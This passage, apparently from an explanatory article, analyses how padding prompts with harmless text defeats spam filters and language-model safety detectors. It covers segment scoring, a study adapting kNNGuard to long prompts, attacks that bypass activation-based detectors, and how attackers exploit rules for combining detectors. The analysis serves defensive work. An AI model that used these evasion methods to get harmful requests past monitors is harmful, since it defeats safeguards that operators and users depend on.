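|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| In two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| With words grouped as spam-like, neutral or legitimate | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Splitting messages in half gave little protection, probably because a long addition can extend into the half that contains the spam. Segments of a fixed size would avoid this, since adding text creates more segments instead of larger ones. Grouping the words worked much better because most of the added words ended up in different groups from the spam-like ones.

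Even this filter caught only 74% of spam when an attacker knew exactly which harmless words it used and added them all to every spam message, and only 77% of the messages it blocked were spam. The filter that classified each message as a whole caught 6% of spam under the same attack. Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a filter that used only spam-like words. Padding had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam.

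Taking the maximum also gives a long harmless document more chances to cause a false alarm. If each of m segments has a false-positive rate of p, independently of the others, the rate for the whole document is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If a detector has a 0.1% chance of falsely flagging each harmless segment, independently of the others, it will falsely flag about 4.9% of harmless documents with 50 segments. If it also catches 80% of attacks at any length, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 800 for a prompt with one segment, but by only about 16 for a document with 50.

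Keeping the false-alarm rate for a whole document at 1% would require a rate of about 0.02% per segment, or one in 5,000. An operator would need tens of thousands of harmless segments to measure such a low rate reliably. Assuming that segments are independent is pessimistic, because segments of the same document tend to resemble each other and false alarms may cluster in a few documents. It's therefore better to measure the false-alarm rate on whole documents of different lengths than to calculate it from single segments.

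### Long prompts and kNNGuard

A November 2026 study, Ronchetti's *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested segment scoring on kNNGuard, a detector for language models that compares a prompt with 50 allowed and 50 disallowed examples. kNNGuard takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token at nine layers and finds the 13 nearest examples at each. It scores the prompt from these examples' labels, giving closer examples more weight. A separate text encoder makes a similar comparison using the prompt's text, and the detector combines the two scores. Because kNNGuard needs disallowed examples, it is only partly absence-based.

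On prompts of up to 256 tokens, the hidden states separated harmful from harmless content with an AUROC of 0.742, averaged over two small models. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the AUROC fell to 0.554, close to guessing. Ronchetti then made three cumulative changes.

| Setup for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens | AUROC, hidden states only | AUROC, combined with text encoder |
|---|---|---|
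| Short reference examples | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| Long reference examples | 0.722 | 0.886 |
| And a text encoder that reads the whole prompt | 0.722 | 0.828 |
| And scores taken every 256 tokens or so | 0.828 | 0.853 |

Matching the length of the reference examples accounted for about 60% of the improvement in the hidden-state score, and windowed scoring for the rest. Much of the original problem therefore came from long prompts looking different from short ones, regardless of content.

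The results are weaker evidence about deliberate padding, because these prompts were naturally long. Harmful content seems to have run throughout them, since the text encoder did about equally well on the first, middle and last sections. The best combined score, 0.886, comes from an encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. A padded prompt might have nothing harmful in those tokens, and the encoder would then miss any harmful content after them.

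The windowed version averages the two highest window scores instead of using the maximum, which raised AUROC on long prompts from 0.815 to 0.828. Averaging makes the detector less sensitive to a single odd window but slightly weakens its protection against padding. If one window scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the result is 0.475, however many harmless windows there are. A prompt with only one window keeps its full score of 0.9, so adding a harmless second window would almost halve the score.

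The hidden-state windows are also not fully independent. Ronchetti reads the hidden state at every 256th token in a single pass through the model, so each reading reflects all the text up to that point. Text added before a malicious request might therefore change the readings taken during the request, although text added at the end can't change earlier readings.

Windowing made the detector worse at a different task, judging whether an answer was consistent with a long passage. Its hidden-state AUROC fell from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came at the end, so most windows contained no answer to check. Segment scoring could fail in the same way on an attack whose parts look harmless separately.

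### Defences that remain

The best protection against padding is an expected signal that the attacker can't produce, such as a valid signature or, less securely, the reply to a secret key. But a general chatbot has few such signals.

A model's activations are harder to forge than text, but Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found that attackers with access to a model's internals could evade anomaly detectors that use activations (*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, 2024).

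Segment scoring is probably the most practical option when users submit long documents. It works best when the malicious passage is recognisable on its own, and its threshold should account for length.

Limiting prompt length leaves less room for padding and reduces false alarms from segment scoring. With five segments instead of 50, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per segment gives about 0.5% per document. A clinic's booking assistant could reasonably reject messages over 100 words, but an assistant that summarises contracts can't. A limit also does little against an attacker who knows what the detector expects. In the spam tests, nine well-chosen words were enough against one filter.

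An operator can also pair an absence-based detector with a presence-based one, and how they are combined matters. Suppose the presence-based detector catches 60% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless inputs, while the absence-based one catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%. Suppose too that their errors are independent, and that padding completely defeats the absence-based detector but doesn't affect the other.

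| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught without padding | Attacks caught with padding | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector fires | 92% | 60% | About 1.5% |
| Both detectors fire | 48% | 0% | 0.005% |

If a system flags an input when either detector raises an alarm, padding can remove only the extra detection that the absence-based detector provides. An attacker can evade a system that requires both alarms by supplying the missing signal. Averaging the two scores carries a similar risk, because a very low score from one detector can cancel a high score from the other.

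Fleshman and colleagues suggest using an ordinary detector in normal conditions and switching to a monotone one when there are signs of an attack. This would preserve accuracy most of the time, but an attacker who avoided triggering the switch would face only the ordinary detector, which is easier to evade. Running both detectors all the time avoids that problem but requires more computation and produces more false alarms.

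The presence-based detector must also withstand padding. If it averages over the whole prompt, or gives harmless words negative weights as the spam filters did, the same added text could defeat both detectors.
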